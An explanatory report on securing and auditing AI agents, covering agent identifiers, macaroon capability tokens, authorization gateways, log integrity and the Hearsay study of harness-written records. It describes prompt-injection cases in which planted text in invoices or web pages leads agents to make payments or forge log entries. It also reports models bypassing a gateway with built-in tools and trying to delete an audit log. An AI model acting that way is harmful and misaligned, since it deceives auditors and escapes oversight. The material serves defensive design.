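AIMS is still a draft, and so was the WIMSE identifier format it depends on, according to slides from the IETF's July meeting. At a June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but thought it felt like a "shopping list of standards", according to the IETF (2026) minutes. Sheffer's main concern was how WIMSE's identity standards fit with OAuth, the common standard for giving a program limited access to a service.

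### One identifier and a key to prove it

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program. In the July 2026 version, the last before adoption, each agent has exactly one identifier, made up of the name of a trust domain and a path within it. If the trust domain is the wholesaler's own systems, the payments agent's identifier might be wholesaler/agents/payments. The identifier must stay the same for as long as the identity exists, so an auditor can follow one agent through the log.

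Anyone can type that name into an entry, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the name to a public key. When the payments agent starts, an identity service checks evidence about the program, such as where it is running and whether anyone has altered its software. If the checks pass, the service issues a credential containing the agent's identifier, its public key and an expiry time. The agent can then prove its identity by signing with the matching private key. It renews the credential before it expires, and the service can repeat its checks each time.

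Kasselman and colleagues say the model itself must not have access to these credentials, because a malicious web page could cause it to disclose them. The harness or some other program has to hold the key and sign for the agent.

Many agents instead use a static API key, a long random string that a service accepts as permission. Kasselman and colleagues call this an "antipattern". Anyone who copies the string can use it, and it does not identify the user, usually stays valid for a long time, and is hard to replace. If a log accepts an API key, its operator can tell only that somebody with the string submitted the entry. AIMS allows one type of credential that works for anyone who copies it, provided it is short-lived, so an operator can follow the draft and still have no proof that the sender holds a cryptographic key.

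### The minimum audit fields

Section 11 of the July version requires a durable, tamper-evident audit log. At a minimum, its events must record:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system for which the agent acted, if there was one
- the resource or tool
- the action the agent requested, and whether the system authorised it
- the time, and an identifier that links related requests
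- any assessment of the agent's condition or risk that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedial step, and its cause

This is stricter than Emirdag's format, where the person behind an action is an optional field. An OAuth access token has separate fields for the agent's identifier and the user's, so it can supply both. But the list covers decisions and not outcomes, so an entry could satisfy it by showing that the payments agent had permission to pay £900, without showing whether the money left the account. The list also has no field for who wrote the entry, so an entry can comply whether it comes from a harness reporting on its own agent or from an independent recorder.

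Kasselman and colleagues do not define a format for these entries. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes one based on a signed permit that a system creates before the agent acts. In the existing software from Munoz's company, Keel API, a credential that belongs to a known agent overrides any other name in the request, so if the ordering agent claims to be the payments agent, the permit still names the ordering agent. Emirdag's format leaves this step to the operator.

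The software also sets a flag to show that the name came from the credential, but the signature does not cover the flag, so someone could change it without invalidating the signature. As of July, the software did not fill in the user for whom an agent acted, so its permits for delegated actions would have lacked a field that AIMS requires.

### Where to keep the signing key

An auditor can trace a signed entry only to the holder of the key that signed it. Emirdag's design uses one key for the whole organisation, and the 1F916 design uses one for each agent. An operator can also give each running copy of an agent its own key. SPIFFE, a widely used identity system that AIMS builds on, issues new short-lived keys along with its credentials.

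| Who has the key | Whom a valid signature identifies | What an auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The wholesaler | Which agent made the entry |
| Each named agent | The payments agent | Which of its 50 copies made the entry |
| Each running copy | Copy 31 of the payments agent | Which agent made the entry, if one program runs several |

A separate key for each running copy is the most useful in an investigation, since one copy may have read a malicious invoice that the other 49 did not. It also requires the most record-keeping, because the identity service must keep a record of which copy received each key long after the key has expired. Otherwise, the auditor will have a valid signature and no way to trace it to that copy. The last row of the table is a problem for agents that create sub-agents inside the same program, because the program can sign for all of them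 with one key.

An operator can combine arrangements. Each running copy could sign its own entries, and the wholesaler could then sign the whole log. Supplier A would need to check only the wholesaler's signature, and the wholesaler's investigators could use the copies' signatures.

When agents share a service account (a login for programs), the log can't show which of them acted. Suppose the wholesaler's three agents all use an account called "automation". The log shows that automation ordered chairs, paid supplier A, and made an unexplained payment of £5,000 at 15:12. Any of the three agents could have made that payment. Adding the agent's name to the text of each entry would not help, because any agent could write another's name. The account also needs the combined permissions of all three agents, so the stock agent can make payments. And the wholesaler can't disable the account for one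 suspect agent without disabling it for the other two.

Passing a user's login token from agent to agent has similar effects. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, point out that every agent then receives all the user's permissions, including those irrelevant to its task, and that it becomes unclear who is accountable. A log that identifies actors by these tokens will attribute all the agents' actions to the user.

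### How a macaroon works

A capability token states what its holder may do. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a capability token for cloud services that any holder can make more restrictive without contacting the service that issued it. Suppose a log service issues macaroons using a secret key K. It chooses an identifier for the token, id, and computes:

s_0 = HMAC(K, id)
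s_i = HMAC(s_(i-1), restriction_i)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions in plain text, and only the last computed value. Each computed value becomes the key for the next step, whereas the HMAC chain that protects a log uses the same secret key at every step.

The holder of a macaroon with two restrictions, "append only" and "before 14:00", has its final value, s_2. To add "at most 20 entries", the holder computes s_3 = HMAC(s_2, "at most 20 entries") and passes on the longer list of restrictions with s_3. To remove "before 14:00", the holder would need s_1, the final value for a macaroon with only the first restriction. The log service used s_1 as the key to compute s_2, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an HMAC's key from its output.

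For the same reason, the holder can't change "before 14:00" to "before 18:00". The holder can add "before 18:00" as a third restriction, but this doesn't extend the deadline, because a request has to satisfy every restriction in the list.

### The stock agent's token

At 13:00 the wholesaler's stock agent begins a stocktake. The log service gives it a macaroon with the identifier T481 and five restrictions:

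1. Log: the wholesaler's shared audit log
2. Operation: append
3. Sender: the stock agent or one of its sub-agents
4. Time: before 14:00
5. Quota: 200 entries

The macaroon consists of T481, these five lines and s_5. The stock agent then starts a sub-agent to count the furniture in bay 4, and its harness adds three restrictions:

6. Sender: the bay 4 sub-agent
7. Time: before 13:15
8. Quota: 20 entries

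The harness computes s_6 from s_5 and restriction 6, then computes s_7 and s_8 in the same way. It gives T481, all eight restrictions and s_8 to the sub-agent, but not s_5. The log service is not involved in these steps.

Restriction 3 has to allow for sub-agents from the start. If it named only the stock agent, no sender could satisfy both it and restriction 6. This does not let the stock agent write under its sub-agent's name, because the log takes the sender's name from the identity credential. For each submission, the log proceeds as follows:

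1. It authenticates the sender by checking its credential and a signature made with its private key.
2. It finds the secret key for T481 and makes sure that nobody has revoked the token.
3. It recomputes the chain from the restrictions in the submission and compares the result with the submitted value.
4. It tests every restriction against the request, the clock and its own counters.
5. It compares any author named in the entry with the authenticated sender.
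6. It adds the entry with the sender's name and the token's identifier, and updates the counters.

Birgisson and colleagues test the restrictions before the chain. Either order gives the same result, but testing the chain first means the log doesn't process forged restrictions.

The log has to keep the counters because a macaroon can't record how often its holder has used it. One counter counts every entry written with T481 or a token derived from it, and another counts only the bay 4 sub-agent's entries. Each of the sub-agent's entries increases both.

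At 13:06 the sub-agent submits "counted 30 chairs in bay 4", its 12th entry and the 87th under T481. The submission passes every check, and the log adds it under the sub-agent's name.

At 13:09 the sub-agent submits an entry that names the payments agent as its author and reports a payment to supplier B. The token is valid and the quota allows another entry, but the named author is not the authenticated sender, so the log rejects the entry at step 5.

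At 13:20, after its token has expired, the sub-agent deletes restriction 7 from the list and submits another count with s_8. The log recomputes the chain from the seven remaining restrictions, gets a different value and refuses the entry at step 3. If the sub-agent had left restriction 7 in place, the log would have refused the entry at step 4.

The operator should record both refusals, since an agent that repeatedly tries to write under another name may be under an attacker's influence. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a token for each tool call and, for every refusal, records the agent, the permission it requested and the reason.

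AgentCap also handles delegation differently. If a parent's token allows b calls until time e and has d further delegations left, the child's token must satisfy b' ≤ b, e' ≤ e and d' < d, and must keep the same action and resource. Because d decreases with each delegation, every chain of delegations must end. The condition on calls, by itself, would let a parent with 200 calls give 200 to each of ten children. The wholesaler's log prevents this with the counter that all tokens derived from T481 share.

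Because macaroons use HMACs, an outside auditor could check T481 only with a key that can also make new tokens. AgentCap uses digital signatures instead, as does Biscuit, another token that holders can narrow. Veski and colleagues chose macaroons because signatures take more computation and Biscuits are larger. HMACs are enough for a log that checks only tokens it issued itself. Signatures are the better choice if the wholesaler and supplier A might later disagree about whether an agent had permission to write.

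### A central list instead

The wholesaler could keep a list of permissions at the log instead of using tokens. The list would allow the stock agent to append up to 200 entries an hour about stock under its own name, and would have similar lines for the ordering and payments agents.

Lists and tokens are two ways of storing the same permissions, which can be laid out in a grid with a row for each log and a column for each agent. A list stores a log's row with the log, while tokens store an agent's column with the agent. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) favours tokens for open systems with short-lived agents, because tokens are easier to scale and let agents delegate without a central authority.

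The list is much easier to audit than tokens, because anyone who reads it can see who may write. When the stock agent's harness makes a token for a sub-agent, the log service has no record of the token until someone uses it. Changes to the list also take effect at the next submission, whereas a token remains valid until it expires or somebody revokes it.

The list of permitted writers is awkward to maintain when sub-agents are short-lived. Somebody has to add the bay 4 sub-agent before it can write and remove it 15 minutes later. If the stock agent's harness does this, it needs permission to change the list, which is part of the power to administer the log. An agent that needs only to append could then admit other writers.

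OAuth token exchange falls between these approaches. The stock agent's harness sends its token to a central service, which returns a narrower one for the sub-agent. The service can record every delegation, but each one requires a network request. Veski and colleagues found that macaroon delegation was about 30 times faster than token exchange, added about half the delay, and used as little as a third of the network traffic. Their design still needs the central service, however. Only that service has the secret key, so other services rely on it to check each macaroon that an agent presents.

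Veski and colleagues also limit the permissions agents receive. The central service compares the user's request with descriptions of more than 3,100 operations and grants only the closest matches. It found exactly the right set over 90% of the time. Append permission for the audit log should probably not depend on this matching, because a user who asks for a salary figure is unlikely to ask for a log entry too.

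For the wholesaler's three permanent agents, a list is simpler and easier to audit. Tokens become worthwhile when those agents create many sub-agents, and the wholesaler could then use the list to limit what each permanent agent may pass on. Standardisation also favours lists and OAuth for the moment. In a talk on combining macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) gave the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

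### A stolen token

A macaroon is a bearer token, so by default it works for anyone who has a copy. If the audit log stored the stock agent's complete macaroon beside each entry, anyone with permission to read the log would have s_5 and could append entries too. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the full token, so the wholesaler's log stores only "T481".

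The first step in the wholesaler's procedure requires a signature made with the sender's private key. A thief who has a copy of the macaroon but not the key can't use it, because the thief can't authenticate as the stock agent and restriction 3 excludes everyone else.

AIMS offers several ways to prove possession of a key. With a WIMSE proof token, the agent's software signs a short statement that names the intended recipient and includes an expiry time and a unique number. The log can then reject a statement meant for another service or one it has already seen. Signed HTTP messages are better for an audit log because the signature also covers a hash of the request's content, so a thief who intercepts the request can't substitute a different entry. The log can also keep the signature as evidence of what the sender submitted.

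This protection has a drawback for short-lived sub-agents, since each needs a credential from the identity service before it can write. According to Madden, a macaroon can instead include a restriction that names a key. The sub-agent could generate its own key pair, and the stock agent's harness could add the public key to the sub-agent's macaroon without contacting anyone. The harness would have to start with a macaroon that wasn't already restricted to the stock agent's key, because no sub-agent could satisfy both restrictions.

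### A misled agent with a valid token

Proof of possession does not stop an attacker who influences the model. If text on a supplier's web page causes the stock agent to record a delivery that never arrived, the log will accept the entry, because the sender and the signature are genuine. Surapani and colleagues regard such attacks as a way around authorization, because the page's author uses authority that a user gave only to the agent. A program misused in this way is traditionally called a confused deputy.

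AgentCap requires the agent to declare a purpose for each call, but the model chooses the declaration, so a misled model can declare a purpose that the policy allows. Suresh and Gao therefore also have AgentCap check where important values came from. Whoever writes the policy marks each source as trusted or untrusted. If the recipient of a payment appears only in untrusted text, such as a supplier's email, AgentCap refuses the payment.

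Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo (949 attacked cases) and InjecAgent (1,054), two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. None of the attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4. They ran each test once, so the results don't show how much the outcome might vary. The protection also depends on a person marking the sources correctly.

This kind of check is harder to apply to audit entries than to payments. An honest entry often has to repeat untrusted text, such as the quantity on a supplier's delivery note, and a log that rejected such entries would lose much of what an auditor needs. The wholesaler could still protect particular fields, for example by accepting a name in an "approved by" field only if it came from the company's approval system. That would have kept out the false entry about the finance director approving a refund, as long as the ordering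 agent could not put the same claim in a free-text field.

### Cutting off a suspect agent

Revoking a macaroon is fairly easy for a log that checks every submission. All tokens derived from T481 share its identifier, so the log can cut off the stock agent and all its sub-agents by rejecting T481. To stop only the bay 4 sub-agent, the log can refuse that sender. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats revocation as an open problem for tokens that services check offline, but a single log with its own revocation list mostly avoids that problem.

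Birgisson and colleagues suggest further methods, such as tokens that last only seconds, or a restriction that requires recent proof from a separate revocation service. Both limit how long a stolen token is useful, but honest agents then need another service in order to write. If the revocation service fails for ten minutes, none of the wholesaler's agents can add entries during that time.

The greater difficulty is that revoking an agent's append permission also ends its record of what it does, perhaps just when the operator most needs it. Suppose the payments agent starts making unusual payments at 14:10. The operator revokes its permission to write to the log at 14:11, but the bank accepts the agent's access token until 14:20, so for nine minutes the agent can make payments but can't record them.

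How serious this is depends on what the harness does when it can't write to the log. Zhou's CATP would block the payments, while NovaFabric would let them continue without log entries.

Unless the harness blocks unrecorded actions, the operator should revoke the agent's power to act before its permission to append to the log. For the payments agent, that means revoking its access to the bank first. Kasselman and colleagues describe signals that can tell services about a revocation, and they require recipients to stop relying on stored permissions without undue delay. The operator should end the append permission only after the bank has confirmed the change or the access token has expired, and should leave some time for late entries about payments the agent had already made.

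Meanwhile, the suspect agent can still add false entries to the shared log. The operator could limit the damage by diverting the agent's entries to a quarantine stream, a separate log with its own hash chain and a lower quota. At 14:11 the log service would add an entry to the main log stating that later entries from the payments agent are in quarantine. An auditor would then know where to find them, and agents that act on entries in the main log would not see them. The quarantined entries might be false, but they would show what the agent claimed to be doing, and investigators could compare those claims with the bank's records.

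Automatic revocation needs the same care. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8 by default. Each anomaly, which can be just a refused request, reduces the score by 30%, so three in a row take it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses permission to write or change things after the second and all its permissions after the third. Recovery is slow because each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. An agent at 0.56 needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8.

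If the wholesaler treated appending as an ordinary write permission under this scheme, an honest agent that twice submitted an entry with an expired token would no longer be able to log. In AgentCap itself, the record would continue because the components that decide on permissions, rather than the agent, write the audit log.

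## A gateway that writes the log for the agent: aiAuthZ

An operator can also deny agents append permission entirely and place a gateway between them and their tools. The gateway decides whether to allow each call and writes the log entry itself. Li and colleagues argue that without such an independent log, no other defence has a reliable record to check against.

*aiAuthZ*, a July 2026 preprint by Sai Varun Kodathala, describes a gateway that writes the log for agents. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agents have no credentials, so they can't change its policy, keys or log. Kodathala is the only author and also wrote the software, so the results below are a developer's tests of their own system.

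With this gateway, the wholesaler's ordering agent could no longer append its false refund entry, because agents can't write to the log. The agent can only ask to use a tool. If it asks for a refund, the gateway records the request and its decision.

### One payment through the gateway

Suppose Priya, a finance clerk at the wholesaler, tells the payments agent to pay £900 to supplier A. Priya has a secret key and a role, which can be owner, member, guest or system. The harness has a service token, which represents the harness and never a user. The payment then goes through these steps:

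1. Priya's software computes an HMAC with her key. It covers her identifier, the session's identifier, a hash of her message, the time, and a nonce (a random value that she uses only once).
2. The gateway checks that the time is within a 300-second window, recomputes the HMAC and makes sure that it has not seen the nonce before. Someone who copies the message and sends it again a minute later fails the last check.
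3. The gateway makes this the session's active message for a limited time. The first verified message also ties the session to Priya, so nobody else can submit messages in it.
4. The model asks to use the payment tool. The harness sends the call to the gateway with the identifiers of the session and the active message. The gateway looks up the user itself and ignores any claim by the harness about who the user is.
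5. The gateway checks whether Priya's role may use the tool. By default it refuses any tool that the policy doesn't mention.
6. The gateway checks the call's arguments, such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, against its rules. Here supplier A must be on the wholesaler's list of payees.
7. The gateway counts the call against a rate limit for that tool, which everyone in the same workspace shares.
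8. The gateway adds a row to the log and returns its verdict. It sends a refusal as an error with a reason, so the harness can't mistake it for the tool's result.

By default, the gateway only decides whether to allow a call and the harness carries it out, so the row, like the entries that AIMS requires, records a decision rather than an outcome. *Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling agents, explicitly allows only decisions in its log. Kodathala's gateway can optionally forward permitted calls itself, which makes it better placed to record results.

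The agent can still partly influence the log. Refused calls don't count towards the rate limit, so an attacker can't use up an honest user's allowance with calls that fail. But each refusal adds a row, so a misled agent could add 100,000 rows by repeating a forbidden call. The operator would need a separate limit on requests to prevent this. The model also still writes the arguments, and a recorded reason can repeat part of them, such as a forbidden file path. An attacker could use the arguments to plant instructions for whoever reads the log.

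### Erasing content without breaking the chain

The hash of row i in the gateway's chain is:

r_i = SHA-256(r_(i-1), i, fields_i)

The fields include the decision and a hash of the content, but not the content itself. The gateway stores the content in separate columns and encrypts it. This lets the operator erase personal data later without changing r_i. If Priya's payment is row 57, the erasure has these effects:

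| Part of row 57 | Does r_57 cover it? | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reason | Yes | Unchanged |
| Hash of the content | Yes | Unchanged |
| Encrypted message and arguments | No | Empty |
| Mark showing that the operator erased the content | No | Added |

An auditor who recomputes r_57 gets the same value as before, so row 58 still links to it. The gateway also adds a new row to record the erasure. If Priya kept her own copy of the message, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the log.

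Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying an encryption key. The gateway instead deletes the encrypted text and keeps the single master key that protects every row, so it can still decrypt copies in backups made before the erasure. If each person's data had its own key, the operator could destroy that key and make the data unreadable in the backups too.

The claim that the content becomes unrecoverable also seems too strong for short entries, because the hash remains and someone might guess the content from it, as with Emirdag's records.

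Erasure also makes the log less useful to investigators. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between actions that appear in a log and actions that someone can reconstruct from it. After the erasure, row 57 still shows that the gateway allowed an action, but an investigator may no longer be able to tell how much the agent paid or to whom. The wholesaler should probably keep payment details longer than details of routine stock queries.

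### What the tests measured

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had access to email, files and a command line. Kodathala ran each scenario five times per model and counted a failure if the model made the dangerous call even once.

Without the gateway, the models refused between 38% of attacks (DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 100% (Fable 5). Qwen3 Max refused 25%, but it faced only four of the scenarios because its provider limited the number of requests. More expensive models didn't reliably refuse more attacks. Opus 4.8 cost about 20 times as much per test as the cheapest model and refused half the attacks.

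The gateway blocked every dangerous call from every model. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the set-up, because the tests treated the caller as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Still, the result shows that the outcome no longer depended on the model.

In nine case studies from *Agents of Chaos*, the full gateway blocked every attack, but a version with argument rules and no check on who sent each message blocked only four. In the other five, the attacker impersonated someone else and used a tool that the owner legitimately needed. A gateway that can't identify the sender has to allow or block such a tool for everyone.

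Kodathala also used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that Suresh and Gao used to test AgentCap. Across two models, the gateway blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and when there was no attack, the share of tasks each model completed fell from 100% to 80%. The attacks had achieved nothing even without the gateway, so on these tasks it mostly made the agents less useful. The blocking came from the list of payees. Checking Priya's identity would not have helped, because an agent that follows planted text still acts with the user's own authority.

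In a further test, Kodathala hid one malicious instruction in otherwise harmless logs of about 500 to 48,000 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored the instruction in the shortest log but tried to follow it in all the longer ones. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts by the five models. This is encouraging for operators whose agents read logs, although the gateway did nothing to stop the models from being misled.

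All of these tests measure tool authorization. None included an attempt to get a false row into the log or to make the gateway attribute a true row to the wrong agent. The closest were software tests of whether the chain exposes edits and deletions, and a live run in which the gateway refused a model's attempt to delete the audit log.

### Whom a row identifies

A row identifies the user fairly well, because only someone with Priya's key (or the gateway, which has a copy) could have produced the active message. It gives much less information about the agent.

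Suppose the ordering agent and the payments agent run in the same harness and both work in Priya's session. They share one service token, so their log rows differ only in the tools and arguments. An investigator has the same problem as with a shared service account. The policy's rules apply to users, roles and workspaces, not to individual agents, so they can't keep the ordering agent from making payments.

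Separate sessions would help only if the harness keeps them apart. The harness supplies the session and message identifiers with each call, and it has those of both agents. An attacker who controls the harness can send the ordering agent's call with the payments agent's identifiers, and the gateway will accept them. An auditor would therefore have to trust the harness to identify the agent, even though Kodathala's design doesn't trust it to identify the user.

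*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which also checks tool calls before they run and signs a record of each decision. It has the opposite gap because, according to Kodathala, it authenticates the agent's passport but not the user behind each message. The wholesaler needs to authenticate both the agent and the user.

One way to identify an agent is to have each of its sessions sign requests with its own key. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a broker, a kind of gateway for coding agents, that works this way. The broker derives each session's identifier from its public key, so one session can't use another's identifier without that session's private key. If the wholesaler added such keys to Kodathala's gateway, each row could name both Priya and the agent. OAuth tokens can already name both, with the agent in the "act" (actor) field that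 *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes. A simpler option is to run each agent in its own harness with its own service token, as long as the gateway records which token it received.

Even the user's name can be misleading, because the active message authorises any permitted calls that follow it, not just the payment Priya asked for. If an invoice contains hidden instructions to pay supplier B as well, and supplier B is on the list of payees, the gateway will allow the payment under Priya's name. Her original message would show that she never asked for it, but erasure removes that message from the log.

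Priya could also claim that the gateway forged her message, because it has her key. Kodathala suggests public-key signatures for operators who need to convince outsiders. The gateway issues a receipt for each message as a QR code, and in tests 94% of these codes could still be verified after changes such as compression, cropping or a screenshot. But the receipt wouldn't settle the dispute, because it covers Priya's message and not the payment, and it also relies on an HMAC.

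*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) also points out that an agent using a person's credential appears in every later log as that person, which makes the gateway's log more important. If the agent uses a shared service account, later logs show the account instead of the person. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a gateway that identifies the user and checks that the user may use the service account before attaching the account's credential. The bank would still see only the service account, so the gateway's log might be the only record that connects the payment to Priya.

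### Calls that bypass the gateway

A gateway can record only the calls that reach it. Kodathala tried the system with two harnesses whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools without calling the gateway, so the gateway had no decision to record.

Kodathala offers several remedies. A program can check the harness's settings and raise an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. The operator can also put the agent on a network where it can connect only to the gateway, with no access to the host's files. The strongest remedy is to keep credentials, such as passwords and keys, on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after permitting it. This works well for payments, because the agent can't pay without the bank credential. It is less effective for actions that need no credential, such as deleting a local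 file.

The arrangement also makes the gateway an attractive target, because an attacker who takes over its machine gets the users' keys and the log. The attacker can then write any row in any user's name, and an auditor could detect the forgery only with an outside record. The attacker can also rewrite the whole log, which only anchoring would expose. The gateway reports its latest hash for anchoring, but the operator has to arrange for an outside party to keep the hash.

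### No record, no action

Like Zhou's CATP, a gateway can hold back an action until the log has accepted a record of it. Commey's broker does this with an authorization record, and adds a final record of the outcome after the payment. If it can't write the final record, it reports the failure but can't undo the payment, so an authorization record without a final record doesn't show whether the payment happened.

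Kodathala's gateway adds a row to the log before it returns a verdict, but the preprint doesn't specify what happens if the log is unavailable. An operator could find out by filling the disk in a test system and then requesting a payment.

HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys, shows the drawback of this rule in practice. Vault can send its audit log to one or more destinations, called audit devices. According to HashiCorp's *Audit Devices*, at least one device must save the entry before Vault completes a request, so Vault can't complete requests if every device is blocked. HashiCorp says that ignoring a blocked device would give attackers an opening, presumably because they could disable the log and then act without leaving a record.

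The drawback is that if Vault's only audit device runs out of space or becomes unreachable, Vault stops responding until someone repairs the device. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* warns that administrators can't get around the problem by adding another device, because Vault can't process that request either. A single entry that is too large for the system log has the same effect. At the wholesaler, a misled agent that fills the log could therefore stop all three agents from working.

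HashiCorp recommends having more than one device. Vault then keeps working as long as one of them can save entries. But each device may miss entries while it is down, so an auditor may have to combine their logs to get a complete one.

Operators don't have to stop everything when audit logging fails. A security control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an organisation to respond to such a failure by alerting the people it has designated and taking whatever further action it has chosen. A stricter version, in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced service, unless the organisation has another way to log. A partial shutdown would suit the wholesaler, which could block payments and orders during an outage but let the stock agent look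 up quantities.

### Completeness and speed under load

Even a log that agents can't write to may lose entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured this loss in a system that divides work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate allows or blocks it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log. An approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once, so an agent can't swap in a different script or reuse an old approval. The log records the decision, the execution, a receipt and the closing of the task, so it is more informative than a log of decisions alone.

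Jing tested the system on 313 cases. When the agent could act directly, 98.3% of attempts to get around the controls succeeded, compared with 7.7% under the full system. The full system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Much of the protection came from the operating system's sandbox, which restricts what programs can reach. Without it, 30.8% of the attempts succeeded. These figures rely on a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, the overall success rate was similar, but different attacks succeeded.

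When Jing ran the cases one at a time, the log had a complete record of every case. When several processes wrote to it at once, many records disappeared:

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost at first | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The fix was to lock the file, write each record in one operation and wait for the disk to confirm it, which made each write take about 4.5 times as long. An operator with a gateway needs this protection too, even if agents can't append to the log, because a busy gateway may run as several processes that share it. Jing also found that the software silently skipped damaged lines when reading the log, so nobody would notice them without a separate count.

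Commey's broker took 0.119 milliseconds to sign and append an audit record, but in these tests it didn't wait for the record to reach the disk. A power failure could therefore erase a record the log had already accepted, even though the action it described had happened. A whole request took 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker did wait for the disk when saving the nonce. It handled about 200 file reads a second with one client and only about 300 with up to 16, because it processes one request at a time.

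Kodathala reports a delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, including two encrypted database writes. This seems too fast for writes that wait for the disk, so the figure probably leaves out the time needed to write a log that survives a crash. Uchibeke measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport. Both delays are short compared with the model calls in Kodathala's tests, which took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. An operator therefore has little reason to risk losing payment records to save time.

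A long log can also slow decisions, because Jing's system searches it to find an approval and check that nobody has used it. In a log of 50,000 lines, which a few hundred decisions a day would produce within a month or two, finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Jing then changed the software to read backwards from the end, which cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. An attacker could still slow the system by presenting very old approvals, and Jing recommends indexing the log or splitting it into parts.

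Jing also tested how the system handles faults, in 32 cases that included an unwritable log, missing policies and malformed requests. The system failed closed, meaning it refused to act, in 87.5% of them. This figure combines all the faults, so it doesn't show how reliably the system stops when only the log fails.

The log's location also affects how easily an agent can delete it. Jing's system runs on one computer and relies on the sandbox to keep the agent away from the log. The sandbox blocked writes outside the agent's workspace, but in one test the agent deleted a decoy file on another drive. An operator who moved the log to a second drive for safety might have made it easier to delete. Kodathala avoids this problem by using a separate machine, as long as the agent has no credentials for it.

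## An experiment on who writes an agent's record: Hearsay

A gateway writes its log on a machine that the agents have no credentials for. A recorder inside the agent's own process (the running program that contains the harness) is easier to install. But code in that process can also write to the recorder, so an auditor has to decide how much to trust the log.

### Recorders inside the agent's process

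Microsoft (2026) designed its Agent Governance Toolkit to work with existing agent frameworks, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. The toolkit checks each tool call against a policy and logs it. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance*, each entry includes the time, the agent's identifier, the event type (such as a permitted call, a blocked call or a delegation to another agent), the resource, the policy decision and the outcome. The toolkit links entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over them.

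Any code in the process that can call the logging function can add an entry. In the tutorial's examples, the caller passes the agent's identifier as ordinary text and nothing checks it, so agents running in the same program could write entries under each other's names.

The toolkit can also save the log to a file and protect each entry with an HMAC. In the tutorial, the program under audit holds the HMAC key, so that program could rebuild the whole chain.

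Operators can also write their own storage code, and the tutorial includes an example for PostgreSQL. The example doesn't save the previous entry's hash. Its integrity check is a placeholder that always reports success, so an operator who copied the code unchanged would see the check pass even if someone had deleted half the rows.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says that the log records what an agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but doesn't verify that the action worked. It also describes the toolkit as middleware inside the application, which can't isolate the agent as an operating system can, so Microsoft recommends adding containers and network controls. If a developer forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows every call by default.

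*halo-record*, a small Python package by Brian Kuan, is for companies that sell agents and need to show customers what those agents did with their data. It records tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals, and stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw arguments. Each record is tagged to show whether the package captured the action itself or imported it from another tool. The hash chain uses no secret key, so a customer can check it without the vendor's help.

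The package runs in the vendor's program and writes to the vendor's file. Its page advertises an audit trail that "the vendor runs but cannot edit". That claim is too strong because, according to the same page, a vendor could delete a bad day's records and recompute the chain. A commenter on the package's launch thread asked why the vendor couldn't edit or reorder records in the same way. Kuan, replying as brian_kuan in *Show HN*, agreed that the protection depends on a schedule for publishing checkpoints.

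Each checkpoint anchors the log with an outside witness. The witness can't detect an action that the recorder never wrote down, although the project's page presents it as a way to prove completeness. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting a witness, and most early users are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

Kuan put the recorder inside the agent because a proxy, which relays traffic between the agent and its model, can't observe what the agent's own code does, such as reading a database or writing a file.

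### A false record with a valid chain

*Hearsay* is a September 2026 preprint by Jiahong Dai and seven colleagues at universities in Singapore and the United States, who added more experiments in November. They first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. None did, and in all sixteen the harness was the only writer. Only three kept an append-only log, and one of those added a checksum that it computed itself.

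A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. People re-judged some of the audit's other findings but not this one, so it depends on two models' reading of the code. The researchers excluded Claude Code because its source isn't public.

They also placed each framework on a scale:

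- Level 0: no lasting record, or one that the software rewrites or deletes in normal use
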